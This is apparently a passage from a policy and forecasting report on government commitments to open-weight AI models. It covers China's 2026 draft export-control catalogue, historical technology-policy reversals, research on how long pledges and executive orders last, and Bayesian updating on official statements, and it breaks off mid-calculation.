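The announcement also contains a rule that took effect immediately. Until the ministries finish revising the catalogue, anyone exporting a listed technology must first register the export on the commerce ministry's website, even if the export was already under way on October 16.

Exporters must register when they transfer ownership of a technology to someone abroad, license a Chinese technology for use abroad, or come under foreign ownership or control. The ministry can require registration in other cases by notice. Exporters must report the parties, the destination, the technology and its intended use, and the expected value of the deal. The ministry leaves them to decide whether their technology is on the list.

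The triggers closely fit one recent case. Manus, a Chinese developer of AI agents, moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in mid-2025, and Meta announced that December that it would buy the company for 2 to 2.5 billion dollars. According to 荣, Chinese ministries opened an investigation within two weeks and banned the purchase in April 2026, and Manus abandoned the deal in August. Under the new rule, officials would have learned of such a sale before it happened. Much of the draft therefore seems to be about Chinese companies selling themselves or their technology, with open weights a side issue.

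Still, an open-source licence is a licence that foreigners can use, so the second trigger could apply to a company that publishes weights, and in practice it evidently does. The rule requires registration but not approval, though the fourth trigger lets the ministry extend the rule by notice. Such a notice, like the letter the American commerce department sent Anthropic in June, could apply to a particular company without a new rule or a comment period.

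### What happened after October 16

On October 22 Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them for use overseas. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) describes this as a new approval, though the announcement requires only registration. Either way, the procedure took at most six days, and a state-affiliated outlet evidently wanted people to know that.

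Then, on November 4, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was still the world's strongest open model a month later. Its predecessor, K3, already exceeded the parameter limit, so K3.1 Pro almost certainly belongs to the restricted class. Moonshot must have registered the release, decided that the rule did not apply, or ignored the rule. Registration seems much more likely than the other two, because the company was about to list its shares in Hong Kong.

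This release is better evidence than any of the official reassurances. If Beijing had meant the draft to stop frontier releases, it would have been strange to allow the best one in the first three weeks. Suppose the release had a 15 percent chance of happening if officials planned to stop such releases soon, and an 80 percent chance if they did not. It should then cut the odds of a planned closure to about a fifth of what they were. The first figure is not lower because a government that intended to tighten the rules only when it finalised the catalogue might have allowed the release anyway.

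The comment period ended on November 15. There were no reports of a final catalogue by early December, so the draft's licensing rules were still a proposal.

### Reversal, carve-out or bargaining chip

It is too early to call the draft a reversal. Only the registration rule is binding so far, and it has not prevented any known release. Even if the ministries adopted the draft unchanged, open publication would receive an automatic licence, which would be hard to call a contradiction of nine years of support. Refusing a licence to a leading open model would contradict that support.

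The draft makes that refusal easier. The subheading of Catherine Thorbecke's opinion article *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (The Straits Times, 2026) reads, "Beijing isn't shutting off the outflow now, but is making clear that it can." To stop a release, officials would no longer need a new rule. They would only need to stop granting the licence automatically. This matters less in China than it would in the United States, because Chinese officials could always pressure a company privately. The Manus case shows that they could also undo a deal after a company had announced it. The draft probably does more to make that power visible than to increase it.

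The text best supports reading the draft as a narrow carve-out. The Global AI Governance Action Plan had called for a free flow of non-sensitive resources, and the draft defines which resources are sensitive. It provides for automatic licences, exempts services and promises to remove technologies that are no longer advanced, as one would expect if officials wanted to keep foreign users while monitoring what leaves the country. The draft was also milder than the leaks. In July the ministry was reportedly discussing limits on foreign downloads, but in October it proposed to license them automatically. Companies argued against tighter controls between July and October, and the ministry says it listened, so lobbying may have protected open weights in China, as it seems to have done in Washington. Alternatively, the sources of the July reports may have described the most extreme option under discussion.

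荣 offers the third reading, in which a list of export controls gives China a bargaining chip and a bottom line in international negotiations on AI governance. The circumstances fit this reading, since Washington had restricted foreigners' access to Anthropic's models in June and kept tightening its semiconductor controls, and the two governments had set up a dialogue on advanced AI in September. China has bargained away export controls before, when it suspended the rare-earth restrictions of October 2025 about a month after announcing them. The ministry denied aiming at any country, in a statement relayed by Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026), but it would have denied this even if the list were meant for bargaining.

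One problem with reading the draft as leverage over Washington is that American firms could still call Chinese models through an API or download their weights, which is what Americans use most. The parts that would hurt them are the limits on buying Chinese AI companies and technology, but Beijing had already shown with Manus that it could block such purchases. If the aim was leverage, it comes from the threat of what a final version could contain. The draft also offers easier exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025. That looks more like an attempt to win over developing countries than an attempt to press Washington.

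These readings can all be partly true. The main explanation seems most likely to be a carve-out with a useful option attached, at perhaps 65 percent, followed by leverage at perhaps 20 percent and the first step of a planned closure at 15 percent. These are judgments, and a single refused or long-delayed release would change them a good deal.

For countries that run Chinese models on their own machines, China's option to tighten its controls matters more than the licences it requires now. *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, an analysis of what the change means for AI sovereignty from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, raises the right question for them in its title. A hospital in Indonesia that runs Kimi K3 can't count on getting the next version, and if it wants the developer to install a restricted model on its servers, the developer will now need a licence.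 A ministry that chose Chinese open models to avoid depending on an American supplier now depends, to a lesser degree, on a Chinese regulator.

### Which signals came first

| Signal | Date in 2026 | Weeks before the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Report of the researchers' list of 63 sectors | June 7 | 19 |
| American restriction on Anthropic's models | June 12 | 18 |
| Start of consultations with companies | June | 15 to 20 |
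| Reuters report on the consultations | July 7 | 14 |
| Xi's endorsement of open source | July 17 | 13 |
| Webster's judgment that Beijing was undecided | August 17 | 9 |

Press reports in July gave about 14 weeks' notice of the October announcement. They correctly identified the ministry and the subject, and TechRepublic also identified the legal instrument. But the announcement included neither the reported limits on start-up funding nor the reported new offence under the National Security Law, and foreign downloads received automatic licences. Leaks of this kind seem to be a better guide to whether a measure is coming than to how harsh it will be, though one case can't establish that, and consultations that come to nothing are easier to forget.

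Officials' public praise of open source did not weaken before the draft, so a forecaster waiting for that sign would have had no warning. The strongest praise came from China's top leader, ten days after the Reuters report, and the ministry then used the same phrase to introduce the controls.

Whether Xi's speech was misleading depends on the question being forecast. Suppose that in late July a forecaster had been asked for two probabilities for the rest of 2026: that China would publish a draft subjecting some open releases to export licensing, and that its leading open laboratory would stop publishing weights. The speech gave no good reason to lower the first, because its security half was fully compatible with licensing. It gave some reason to lower the second, and Moonshot's release in November was consistent with that. The consultations should have raised both, but the first by much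 more, since officials who call in companies to discuss export controls usually have a control in mind and may not yet have decided how strict to make it.

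## Past reversals in technology policy, and how often announced policies last

By early December 2026 neither Washington nor Beijing had clearly broken its word on open weights, so their records can't show what a finished reversal looks like. The six finished reversals below involve other technologies, from encryption software in the 1990s to rare earths in 2025. They show how reversals happen, which signs came first and what the governments lost by reversing. They can't show how often reversals happen, because the list includes only cases where a government changed course. Studies that started from long lists of promises and orders and checked what became of them are a better source for that.

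### Encryption software, 1993 to 2000

Encryption is the closest precedent for open weights, since it also involved things that anyone could copy once somebody had published them.

In the early 1990s, American law classified strong encryption software as a munition, and the government generally refused to license exports with keys longer than 40 bits. On April 16, 1993, the Clinton administration announced a plan for the domestic market, the Clipper chip, which the National Security Agency had designed to encrypt telephone calls. Two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, so that police with legal authority could combine the halves and listen in. Manufacturers did not have to use the chip, and in February 1994 the Commerce Department adopted the plan as a voluntary standard for federal agencies.

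Few people outside the government wanted the Clipper chip, which encrypted communications but gave the government a way to read them. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that a user could keep the encryption and defeat the government's access. Foreign companies were also selling strong encryption products that American companies could not export. The government loosened its export rules in stages. In late 1996 Clinton moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's ordinary export controls, and companies could export 56-bit products if they promised to build in a way to recover keys. In 1998 officials dropped that condition. On January 14, 2000, Commerce let companies sell retail products of any strength to most countries after a single technical review.

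The retreat took 81 months, and the signs were public for most of that time. The National Research Council recommended looser encryption controls in 1996. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, broke a 56-bit key in under three days with a machine that cost less than $250,000. By 1999 most members of the House had co-sponsored a bill to relax the controls, and a federal appeals panel had ruled that the limits on publishing encryption source code violated free speech. A forecaster who predicted the change in 1996 would have been right about the direction but could still have lost points on the date in each of the next three years.

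Reversing cost the administration very little, because the people who cared most about the old policy were the software companies that hated it.

The 2000 US rule also let anyone post open-source encryption code online, provided they notified the government. China's October 2026 registration rule works similarly. The US notice requirement never became a control on publication, and in 2021 the Commerce Department dropped it for most published code. This is one case in a different political system, but it is a reason not to treat every notice requirement as the first step toward a ban.

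### Britain and Huawei, January to July 2020

On January 28, 2020, the British government decided to let the Chinese company Huawei help build the country's 5G mobile networks. It barred Huawei from their sensitive core and capped its share of the rest at 35 percent. The decision followed a formal security review and came with a statement to Parliament, but it was not yet backed by law.

On July 14, five and a half months later, the government told operators to stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment by the end of the year and gave them until the end of 2027 to remove what they had.

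Ministers attributed the reversal to an American rule of May 15 that restricted chipmakers everywhere from using American tools to make Huawei's chips. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre concluded that Huawei would have to turn to other suppliers, and that the centre could no longer vouch for the security of future equipment. This explanation was true, but the rule also gave ministers a respectable way to do what many in their own party wanted. On March 10, two months before the rule, 38 Conservative MPs had voted against their own government over Huawei and cut its majority to 24. That rebellion was the clearest early warning of the reversal.

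The reversal did the government almost no harm at home. China protested, and the telecoms operators paid for the change. Ministers estimated that the combined restrictions would cost up to 2 billion pounds and cause two to three years of delay.

The ban took much longer to take legal effect. Parliament passed the necessary act in November 2021, and ministers sent operators binding notices in October 2022, 27 months after the announcement. The companies had been planning around the ban throughout that time.

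### India's two-week permission rule, March 2024

In April 2023 India's technology ministry told Parliament that it was not considering a law to regulate the growth of AI. On March 1, 2024, the same ministry issued an advisory telling online platforms to get the government's "explicit permission" before offering unreliable or insufficiently tested AI models to Indian users. About a week earlier Google's Gemini had given an answer about Prime Minister Narendra Modi that angered the government.

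Founders of AI companies in India and abroad immediately criticized the advisory. On March 4 the junior technology minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, said the permission requirement applied only to large platforms, not startups. On March 15 a new advisory dropped the requirement and asked platforms to label unreliable output instead.

India reversed itself twice, first after 11 months and then after two weeks. Neither reversal required a vote or a comment period, and neither visibly hurt the government politically. Lawyers doubted that an advisory could create a licensing scheme, which made it easy to issue and withdraw. The March 1 reversal is more worrying for open weights, because a calm statement to Parliament did not protect developers once a model had embarrassed the government.

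### Nvidia's H20 chip, April to July 2025

Nvidia designed the H20 to stay just within the American export limits of October 2023 so it could keep selling AI chips in China. On April 9, 2025, NPR reported that the Trump administration had dropped a plan to restrict the chip after Jensen Huang attended a dinner at the president's Florida club. On the same day, the government told Nvidia it now needed a licence to sell the H20 in China. The company wrote off $4.5 billion as a result.

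Three months later, on July 14, Nvidia said officials had assured it they would grant the licences. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the change to a deal over Chinese exports of rare-earth magnets, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the restriction as a negotiating chip. The talks between the two governments in Geneva in May and London in June, and Huang's meeting with Trump a few days before the announcement, were better warnings of the change than any official statement.

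In August 2025 Nvidia agreed to pay the American government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales in China. By then Chinese regulators had summoned the company over alleged security flaws and begun discouraging Chinese firms from buying the chip, so Nvidia sold very few. In December Trump said he would allow sales of the much stronger H200 in return for 25 percent of the revenue, and Commerce wrote a looser licensing policy into a rule in January 2026. Lawmakers from both parties had objected since July, but their objections did not change the policy.

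Officials imposed the H20 restriction by letter and later gave an assurance that eased it, but the licence requirement stayed in force throughout. A question asking whether the United States would "lift its restriction on the H20" by September 2025 would have had to define "lift" carefully.

### The pause that the European Commission ruled out

On July 3, 2025, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the European Commission to delay parts of the AI Act for two years. The next day, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told reporters that there was no pause and no grace period. On November 19, the Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring, by up to 16 months.

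The denial was firm, but it came from a spokesperson. A more senior official, technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen, had already said in June that the Commission should not rule out postponing parts of the Act if the technical standards were late, which they were. A forecaster who had read her statement and checked on the standards would have done better than one who relied on the denial.

The Commission kept part of its promise. The duties on developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025 as planned, including those from which some open-weight developers are exempt.

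The European Parliament approved the delay to the AI Act in mid-June 2026, in a package that also banned "nudifier" apps, according to its press release *AI Act* (2026). EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that member governments gave final approval on June 29, about five weeks before most of the high-risk rules would have started to apply. The Act will now take full effect in 2028, according to the Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026.

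The change took a little over seven months from proposal to approval, whereas European legislation usually takes more than a year. European law can therefore change faster than usual when a deadline is close and industry, the Commission and most governments want the same thing. The same Act contains the exemption for open-weight models. Removing it would meet more resistance because industry likes it, but legislators could move just as fast if they agreed.

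Digital-rights groups complained that the Commission was weakening the Act, while others thought it had done too little. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) called the changes more cosmetic than real and argued that Brussels had only gained time. Nobody seems to have lost a job or an election for going back on the denial.

### China's rare-earth controls, October to November 2025

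China refines more than 90 percent of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, electronics and weapons. On October 9, 2025, it announced its broadest controls on them so far. The new rules required export licences for five more elements and, for the first time, covered goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths. The announcements were binding, and the ministry that issued them defended them on grounds of national security.

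China announced new export controls on rare earths on October 9, 2025, and Trump threatened an extra tariff of 100 percent the next day. He and Xi met on October 30, and on November 7, 29 days after the announcement, China suspended the new controls for a year. The rules on five of the rare earth elements would have taken effect the following day.

China suspended its new rare earth controls but did not repeal them. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reported that on November 9, 2026, just before the one-year suspension was due to end, the government extended it by only two months. China was still negotiating a broader trade deal with Washington, according to Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026). The American rule on affiliates of restricted companies is also on hold until January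 10.

The controls that China left in place are just as informative. Makers of strong magnets rely on terbium and dysprosium, two of the seven other elements that China put under a licensing requirement in April 2025, with officials deciding each application separately. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) stresses that this requirement remains in force. According to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), the ministry also suspended an older ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, until January 27, 2027, but kept a ban on sales to American military users.

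So the same ministry gave up some controls and kept others in a single negotiation. The rare-earth rules it gave up were the newest and broadest, which had most alarmed foreign governments. If China finalises its AI catalogue and later wants something from Washington, the latest additions would be the natural ones to suspend.

### Which causes recur

| Case | Legal form of the first position | Direction of the change | Months | What had changed | Earliest clear warning | Political price |
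|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipper chip and encryption exports | Voluntary standard, export rules | Looser | 81 | Foreign competition, lobbying, a court ruling | Partial loosening in 1996 | None; industry welcomed it |
| Britain and Huawei | Government decision, no statute | Tighter | 5.5 | American chip rule, revolt in the governing party | MPs' vote in March 2020 | Protest from China |
| India's AI advisory | Advisory of doubtful force | Looser | 0.5 | Outcry from founders | Minister's clarification after three days | None visible |
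| Nvidia H20 | Letter to one company | Looser | 3 | Trade deal, lobbying | Talks in May and June | Complaints in Congress |
| EU AI Act | Spokesperson's denial | Looser | 4.5 to the proposal, 12 to the law | Late standards, lobbying | Commissioner's remark before the denial | Complaints from campaigners |
| China's rare earths | Binding announcements | Looser | 1 | Tariff threat, trade deal | Summit already planned | None visible |

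Companies lobbied in four of the six cases. Two involved a trade deal, but the H20 and rare-earth cases were part of one long negotiation between the same two governments, so they count for less than two independent cases. Foreign pressure moved Britain and China. Only Britain cited a new security finding, which concerned where Huawei would get its chips rather than any new flaw in its equipment.

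Five of the six governments ended up with looser policies. Open-weight developers worry about the opposite change, from a friendly statement to a restriction, which among the six only Britain made. India's advisory and the American letter to Nvidia also began as sudden restrictions, but officials withdrew one and softened the other within months. What happened after each restriction depended largely on who objected. Nvidia and the Indian founders could get officials to listen, while Huawei had little support left in the British Parliament. In Washington, American open-weight developers seem closer to Nvidia's position and Chinese laboratories to Huawei's.

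None of the six governments abandoned its earlier policy entirely. The United States still reviewed encryption exports after 2000, Britain gave operators more than seven years to remove Huawei's equipment, and India replaced its permission requirement for some AI models with a labeling requirement. If a government turns against open-weight models, it will probably restrict some of them and keep endorsing the others.

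### Whether earlier promises slowed anyone down

Most of the announced policies in these cases did not last. Britain, India and the European Commission all contradicted their own public statements within a year. The Clinton administration kept its controls on encryption exports for nearly seven years, but the FBI and the National Security Agency wanted those controls, which explains the delay better than any wish to look consistent.

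The best candidate for a promise that did constrain policy also comes from the encryption dispute. In October 1996 Vice President Al Gore said that Americans would remain free to use any encryption they liked within the United States. Eleven months later the FBI's director, Louis Freeh, urged Congress to ensure that police could unscramble domestic encrypted messages. The White House did not take up the idea, and no such law passed. Audience costs may have helped the promise hold, but the promise was at most one obstacle among several, since a House committee also voted the idea down, software companies fought it, and courts might well have rejected it.

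Earlier statements did seem to affect how governments reversed course. The Commission moved deadlines and kept the obligations, China suspended its rules without repealing them, and the American government kept the licence requirement while promising to grant licences. In each case, officials could deny that they had reversed the policy. Forecasters should be wary of questions that resolve on words like "repeal", "ban" or "abandon", because a government that cares about looking consistent will avoid such words.

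### Why six reversals give no rate

The reversal rate would be 20 percent if the six cases came from 30 comparable announcements, and 1 percent if they came from 600. We can't tell from the table which is closer, because nobody counted the announcements that held.

The same gap undermines claims about causes. Companies lobbied in four of the six cases, but they lobby against nearly every technology policy that costs them money, including many that survive. China's April 2025 licensing system for rare earths faced the same foreign pressure as the October controls and is still in force. Testing whether lobbying or foreign pressure predicts reversal would require comparing how often each occurs before reversals with how often each occurs when policies stay in place.

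Choosing by outcome also makes reversals look fast. Five of the six governments first changed course within six months. A flip within weeks makes headlines, and people remember it as a reversal, whereas a policy that a government drops after six years usually passes for ordinary change. (Encryption made the list because the dispute became famous.)

To measure how often announced policies last, researchers have to compile a full list of statements, such as every technology commitment in a year of White House documents, before knowing how they turned out, and then follow each one for a fixed period. Political scientists have done this for election pledges and executive orders.

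### Election pledges

*The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges* (Thomson, Royed and colleagues, 2017) covers more than 20,000 pledges from 57 election campaigns in 12 countries. Parties that entered government fulfilled a clear majority of their pledges at least partly, much more than most people expect of politicians, and for some parties the share was well over 80 percent.

A manuscript of the same study, Thomson, Royed and colleagues (2016), gives figures for a slightly smaller set of 18,743 pledges. Governing parties at least partly kept 5,044 of their 8,547 pledges, or 59 percent. British governments, all single-party majorities, kept 86 percent. In Sweden, single-party minority governments kept 87 percent, and a majority coalition kept 68 percent.

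Sharing power mattered most to whether a party kept its pledges. The odds that a party in a majority coalition kept a pledge were about a third of those for a party governing alone with a majority (an odds ratio of 0.34). If the party governing alone kept 80 percent of its pledges (odds of 4 to 1), the coalition party would keep about 58 percent (odds of about 1.36 to 1). Single-party governments without a majority did no worse than those with one. Within a coalition, parties were more likely to keep a pledge if they held the prime minister's office or if a partner had made a similar pledge, while running the relevant ministry made no detectable difference. In the United States, the president's party at least partly kept a little over 60 percent of its pledges.

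Governing parties at least partly kept 671 of 755 pledges to leave things as they were, or 89 percent. For the other pledges, which promised a change, the figure works out at 56 percent. The researchers set the smaller group aside, but it is the most useful one for open weights. A promise to leave the release of weights alone is easier to keep because it requires no new law, whereas a promise of more computing for open developers needs a budget and an agency. The American record since 2025 fits this pattern.

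Even so, 89 percent is too high for a forecast about the strongest models. A government that required licenses for only the three best open models and left the rest alone might well count as keeping its pledge "at least partly." The pledges also covered every kind of policy, including many that nobody was tempted to change, while open models become more dangerous with each release.

The study would have excluded many endorsements. The researchers accepted soft wording such as "we support" only where someone could later check whether the promised act or result had happened, so they excluded lines like "we support fair treatment for all". By that test, the Action Plan's promise of a "supportive environment" for open models is not a pledge, and Xi's encouragement of open source probably isn't one either. Section 3(c) of the June 2026 order comes closer, because anyone can check whether a licensing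 requirement exists.

A pledge can be fulfilled without having influenced policy. In Germany, 45 percent of the opposition parties' pledges were at least partly fulfilled. Some were things any government would have done, and some matched what the governing parties had promised. Likewise, an endorsement of open weights that already suits the government's interests will look like a kept promise even if it had no effect on policy.

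All 12 countries are democracies, so the figures don't apply directly to China. They also cover promises that parties made to voters before an election. An endorsement from a sitting government has a smaller audience, which should make it easier to drop, but it comes from people who already know the constraints of the job, which should make it more realistic. The study can't show which effect is stronger.

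### Executive orders

Any president can revoke a predecessor's executive order alone, so these orders are a good test of how long a policy lasts when only politics protects it. Thrower (2017), in *To Revoke or Not Revoke*, studied their survival between 1937 and 2013 using survival analysis, which accounts for orders that no president has yet revoked. Thrower found that an order's lifespan depended on both its fixed features and the later political climate. Presidents tend to revoke the orders of predecessors they disagree with. Thrower also expected orders to be more vulnerable if the president who signed them had a Congress controlled by the same party, and so had less need to compromise.

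Presidents have revoked about a quarter of the nearly 6,500 executive orders issued between 1937 and January 2021. A non-ceremonial order has about an 11 percent chance of being revoked in the next full presidential term. That chance is about 4.5 percentage points higher when the next president comes from the other party, and about 3 points higher for orders signed under one-party control.

These averages include more than 360 orders that Ronald Reagan cancelled at once in 1986, which the White House described as obsolete or inactive. Without that mass cancellation, the share of orders ever revoked would fall from about a quarter to about a fifth. *Between Two Fires*, a later study, also counts amendments. It found that presidents had altered half of all orders issued between 1949 and 2013, revoking 31 percent and amending 21 percent. They altered fewer when they faced a hostile or united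 Congress, or when the public disapproved of them. Counts of revocations miss orders that agencies ignore, which can stay on the books for decades.

Revocations of executive orders cluster at the start of a presidency. In their first year, George W. Bush revoked 25 of Bill Clinton's orders, Barack Obama revoked 9 of Bush's, and Trump revoked 11 of Obama's. Trump revoked Biden's AI safety order, then less than 15 months old, on the day he returned to office. The riskiest date for an American endorsement is therefore January 20, 2029, and a forecasting question that closes before then excludes most of this risk.

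Party turnover matters most on issues that divide the parties. Since the 1980s, every president who took over from the other party has rescinded or reinstated the rule that denies American aid to foreign groups providing abortions. Open weights have not divided the parties this way so far, and administrations of both parties have left them unrestricted. A new president from the other party would therefore probably be less likely to reverse an endorsement of open weights than to reverse a typical executive order.

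Whether an order lasts also depends on what it does. Presidents have revoked 30 percent of orders that only set a policy, and 21 percent of orders that directly released, moved or assigned something the government owned, such as land or equipment. Reversing the second kind often achieves little. In 2015 Obama recalled some military equipment from police forces. Trump cancelled the order in 2017, but the Defense Department had already scrapped much of the equipment, so the cancellation changed nothing in practice. A declassified document is the closest match to a published model, since no order can make it secret again. If a government paid for an open model and published it, a successor would have little to gain from reversing that decision, though it could still stop the next release.

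An order can also last because it strengthens the people who benefit from it. *Persistent Unilateral Action* offers a formal theory in which a sympathetic president acts alone on behalf of a weak group, the policy strengthens the group, and opposition to it softens, so later presidents leave the policy in place. Startups that build on open models could become such a group. Under this theory, an order that gave them money or customers would be more likely to last than one that only praised them.

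Data on executive orders apply less well to endorsements than they appear to, because most official support for open weights has never been in an executive order. Officials can drop a position taken in a speech or strategy document by no longer mentioning it, which leaves no formal revocation to count. The order data also come from one country and mostly measure how presidents treat their predecessors' orders, so they are little help in forecasting whether presidents will contradict their own endorsements.

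### Rules that agencies plan to issue

When a government announces a restriction or protection, forecasters should next estimate whether it will appear on time. American agencies list the rules they are working on in the Unified Agenda, which comes out twice a year with an estimated date for each step. The Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises federal agencies on procedure, found that the agenda predicts some actions reasonably well and others poorly. Estimated dates may be wrong, agencies sometimes list a rule as long-term when they are about to issue it, and some entries vanish without explanation. A draft rule on AI hardware exports similarly disappeared from a public tracker in March 2026. Agencies may also issue rules that never appeared in the agenda, so the absence of a rule on model weights is only weak evidence that none is coming.

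The agenda alone doesn't show how often agencies issue rules on time. Dobkin (2026) counted 3,954 entries in the July 2026 edition, of which 2,518 were active, 808 were long-term and 628 were complete. About 39 percent of the active entries, 985 of them, had reached the final-rule stage. But an entry can stay at that stage for years, and "complete" includes rules that agencies withdrew. ACUS recommended that agencies reconsider any entry that had stayed at the proposed or final stage for three editions in a row, about 18 months. A forecaster can apply the same test to a promised AI rule and sharply lower the estimated chance that it will be issued if the rule fails it.

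In the cases above, formal acts also came well after announcements. Britain took 27 months to turn its Huawei decision into binding notices. The Commerce Department took 18 months to rescind the 2025 diffusion rule after publicly disowning it, and the European Union took seven months to pass a delay despite a hard deadline. But the letters to Nvidia and Anthropic took effect immediately. For a question about formal restrictions on open weights that closes within a year, most of the probability of a "yes" should come from measures that skip the ordinary procedure, such as export-control letters and interim rules.

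## Turning a statement into a probability

When an official praises open weights, a forecaster can use Bayes' rule to calculate how far to move a probability. The example here is whether, by December 31, 2027, a binding US federal rule will require American developers to get approval before publishing model weights. The probabilities given for this question are illustrative, and a reader who disagrees with one can replace it and redo the calculation.

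### What counts as a yes

If "binding" means that a developer would face a legal penalty for publishing without approval, then statutes, final and interim regulations, and licence letters to a single company would all count. The White House's testing scheme would not, even though industry executives thought it risky to skip the review (Ramkumar, 2026, *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*). That scheme, which Conner calls de facto licensing, could therefore get much stricter without counting as binding.

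An export rule makes the answer "yes" if it covers posting weights on a public website, even if a court later strikes the rule down. A rule that restricts only Chinese models does not count.

These choices affect the forecast as much as most evidence will. A version that excluded letters to single companies might start at 7 percent, while this one starts at 12.

The 12 percent comes from two base rates, both about 11 percent: the share of pledges to leave things alone that governing parties broke, and the chance that a president's order is revoked in the next term. Neither fits this case well. The window here is only 13 months, which should lower the estimate, and open models become more dangerous with each release, which should raise it. The 12 percent already accounts for everything known in early December 2026, including the AI Action Plan and the exemption for open models, so a forecaster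 who starts there can't use the exemption again to lower the estimate.

### The arithmetic

Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so 12 percent is 0.12 / 0.88, or 0.136. In this form Bayes' rule is a multiplication:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

In the table below, the likelihood ratio is the first probability divided by the second. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds converts them back to a probability.

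| Evidence | Probability if a rule is coming | Probability if not | Likelihood ratio | Forecast, starting from 12% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine speech in favour of open weights | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.89 | 10.8% |
| Statutory safe harbour for publishing weights | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 3.3% |
| Credible report of consultations on restrictions | 0.6 | 0.1 | 6 | 45% |

For the speech, multiplying the odds of 0.136 by the likelihood ratio of 0.89 gives odds of 0.121, or a probability of 10.8 percent. The speech barely changes the probability because a government about to restrict open weights would very likely give it too.

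A safe harbour is a law that stops agencies from requiring a licence to publish weights. It moves the forecast much further, partly because it shows what Congress wants and partly because officials would have to get around it. The first probability is 0.1 rather than zero because such laws usually have exceptions, and one for national security could be broad enough to allow a licensing rule.

The report of consultations has the largest effect and is the easiest to get wrong. Its ratio depends heavily on how often such reports appear when no rule is on the way. If that happens 20 percent of the time, the ratio is 3 and the forecast is 29 percent. If it happens 5 percent of the time, the ratio is 12 and the forecast is 62 percent. Washington discussed half a dozen measures against Chinese models in 2026 and put hardly any into force, so a rate of 10 percent may be too low, and a forecast of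 29 percent may be more accurate than 45 percent.

Most of the work is estimating what officials would have said and leaked if the government were never going to restrict anything. People tend to ask only how well the evidence fits the outcome they have in mind.

### Counting one endorsement many times

Routine speeches by officials aren't independent evidence. One office drafts the talking points, and once officials have given the first speech they will probably give the rest whatever they are planning. Suppose they give ten in a year. If each speech after the first has a probability of 0.95 when a rule is coming and 0.97 when it isn't, all ten bring the forecast down to 9.1 percent. Treating the speeches as independent would mean multiplying the odds by 0.89 ten times, which would bring the forecast down to 4 percent and make ten speeches nearly as reassuring as an act of Congress.

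Press reports have the same problem. Ramkumar's report and Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, described the same new guidelines within a day of each other, and other outlets carried the story. Together they should count as one piece of evidence or a little more. They do help with details, since both describe an exemption for open models made by American companies, while Bloomberg's sources said it also covered Chinese ones. A forecaster can be confident that some exemption existed but much less confident about its scope.

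### Who spoke, and to whom

A speech by a White House adviser at a developers' conference is the routine case in the table. Suppose instead that the head of the export-control office tells a Senate committee that the office has no plans to license the publication of weights. That official would have to sign the rule, and senators would remember the answer. If the probability of this testimony is 0.3 when a rule is coming and 0.6 when it isn't, the ratio is 0.5 and the forecast drops to 6.4 percent.

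Statements from outside government should be read differently. On December 2, 2026, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). This is a reason to raise the forecast of a restriction, because trade groups lobby hardest when they are worried, but also a reason to lower it, because their lobbying makes a restriction harder to pass. A likelihood ratio of about one seems right.

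### Silence and denials

The absence of an expected speech is also evidence. If a government was expected to praise open weights and didn't, the table's numbers give a ratio of 0.2 / 0.1, or 2, which raises the forecast from 12 to 21 percent. This works only when a speech was likely, for instance when a minister who praised open models at the last three annual conferences doesn't mention them at the fourth. It doesn't apply to the August 2026 list of critical technologies, which left out open weights, because there was no particular reason to expect them on it.

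The effect of silence on the forecast also depends on the size of the two probabilities, not just their ratio. Suppose Congress passes nothing. If the probabilities of a safe harbour are 0.1 and 0.4, inaction has a ratio of 0.9 / 0.6 and lifts the forecast to 17 percent. If they are 0.01 and 0.04, which is more like the real Congress, the ratio for a safe harbour is still 0.25, but its absence lifts the forecast only to 12.3 percent.

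Denials come after rumours, so a forecaster has to weigh both. Suppose a credible report of consultations has raised the forecast to 45 percent, and a spokesperson then denies it. Governments usually deny such reports, say with probability 0.7 if a rule is coming and 0.85 if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 0.82, which lowers the forecast to 40 percent. Someone who hears only the denial should end up above 12 percent, because the denial implies that there was a report. The denial itself still lowers the forecast, contrary to the old joke that nothing is true until officials deny it, which would require a ratio above one.

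Some denials are stronger evidence than this. An on-the-record statement from the commerce secretary that the department would issue no such rule in 2027 might have a probability of 0.2 if the rule were coming and 0.5 if it were not. That would lower the forecast from 45 to 25 percent.

### Promises about the wrong thing

An official's promise that Americans will never need permission to release a model at home does not cover exports, so an export rule could still require a licence for the same release.

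Suppose 9 of the 12 points come from export controls and 3 from every other route. A firm promise against domestic licensing has a probability of 0.1 if a domestic rule is coming and 0.4 otherwise, including when an export rule is coming. The calculation now has three outcomes, each weighted by how well it predicts the promise:

- export rule: 0.09 × 0.4 = 0.036
- domestic rule: 0.03 × 0.1 = 0.003
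- no rule: 0.88 × 0.4 = 0.352

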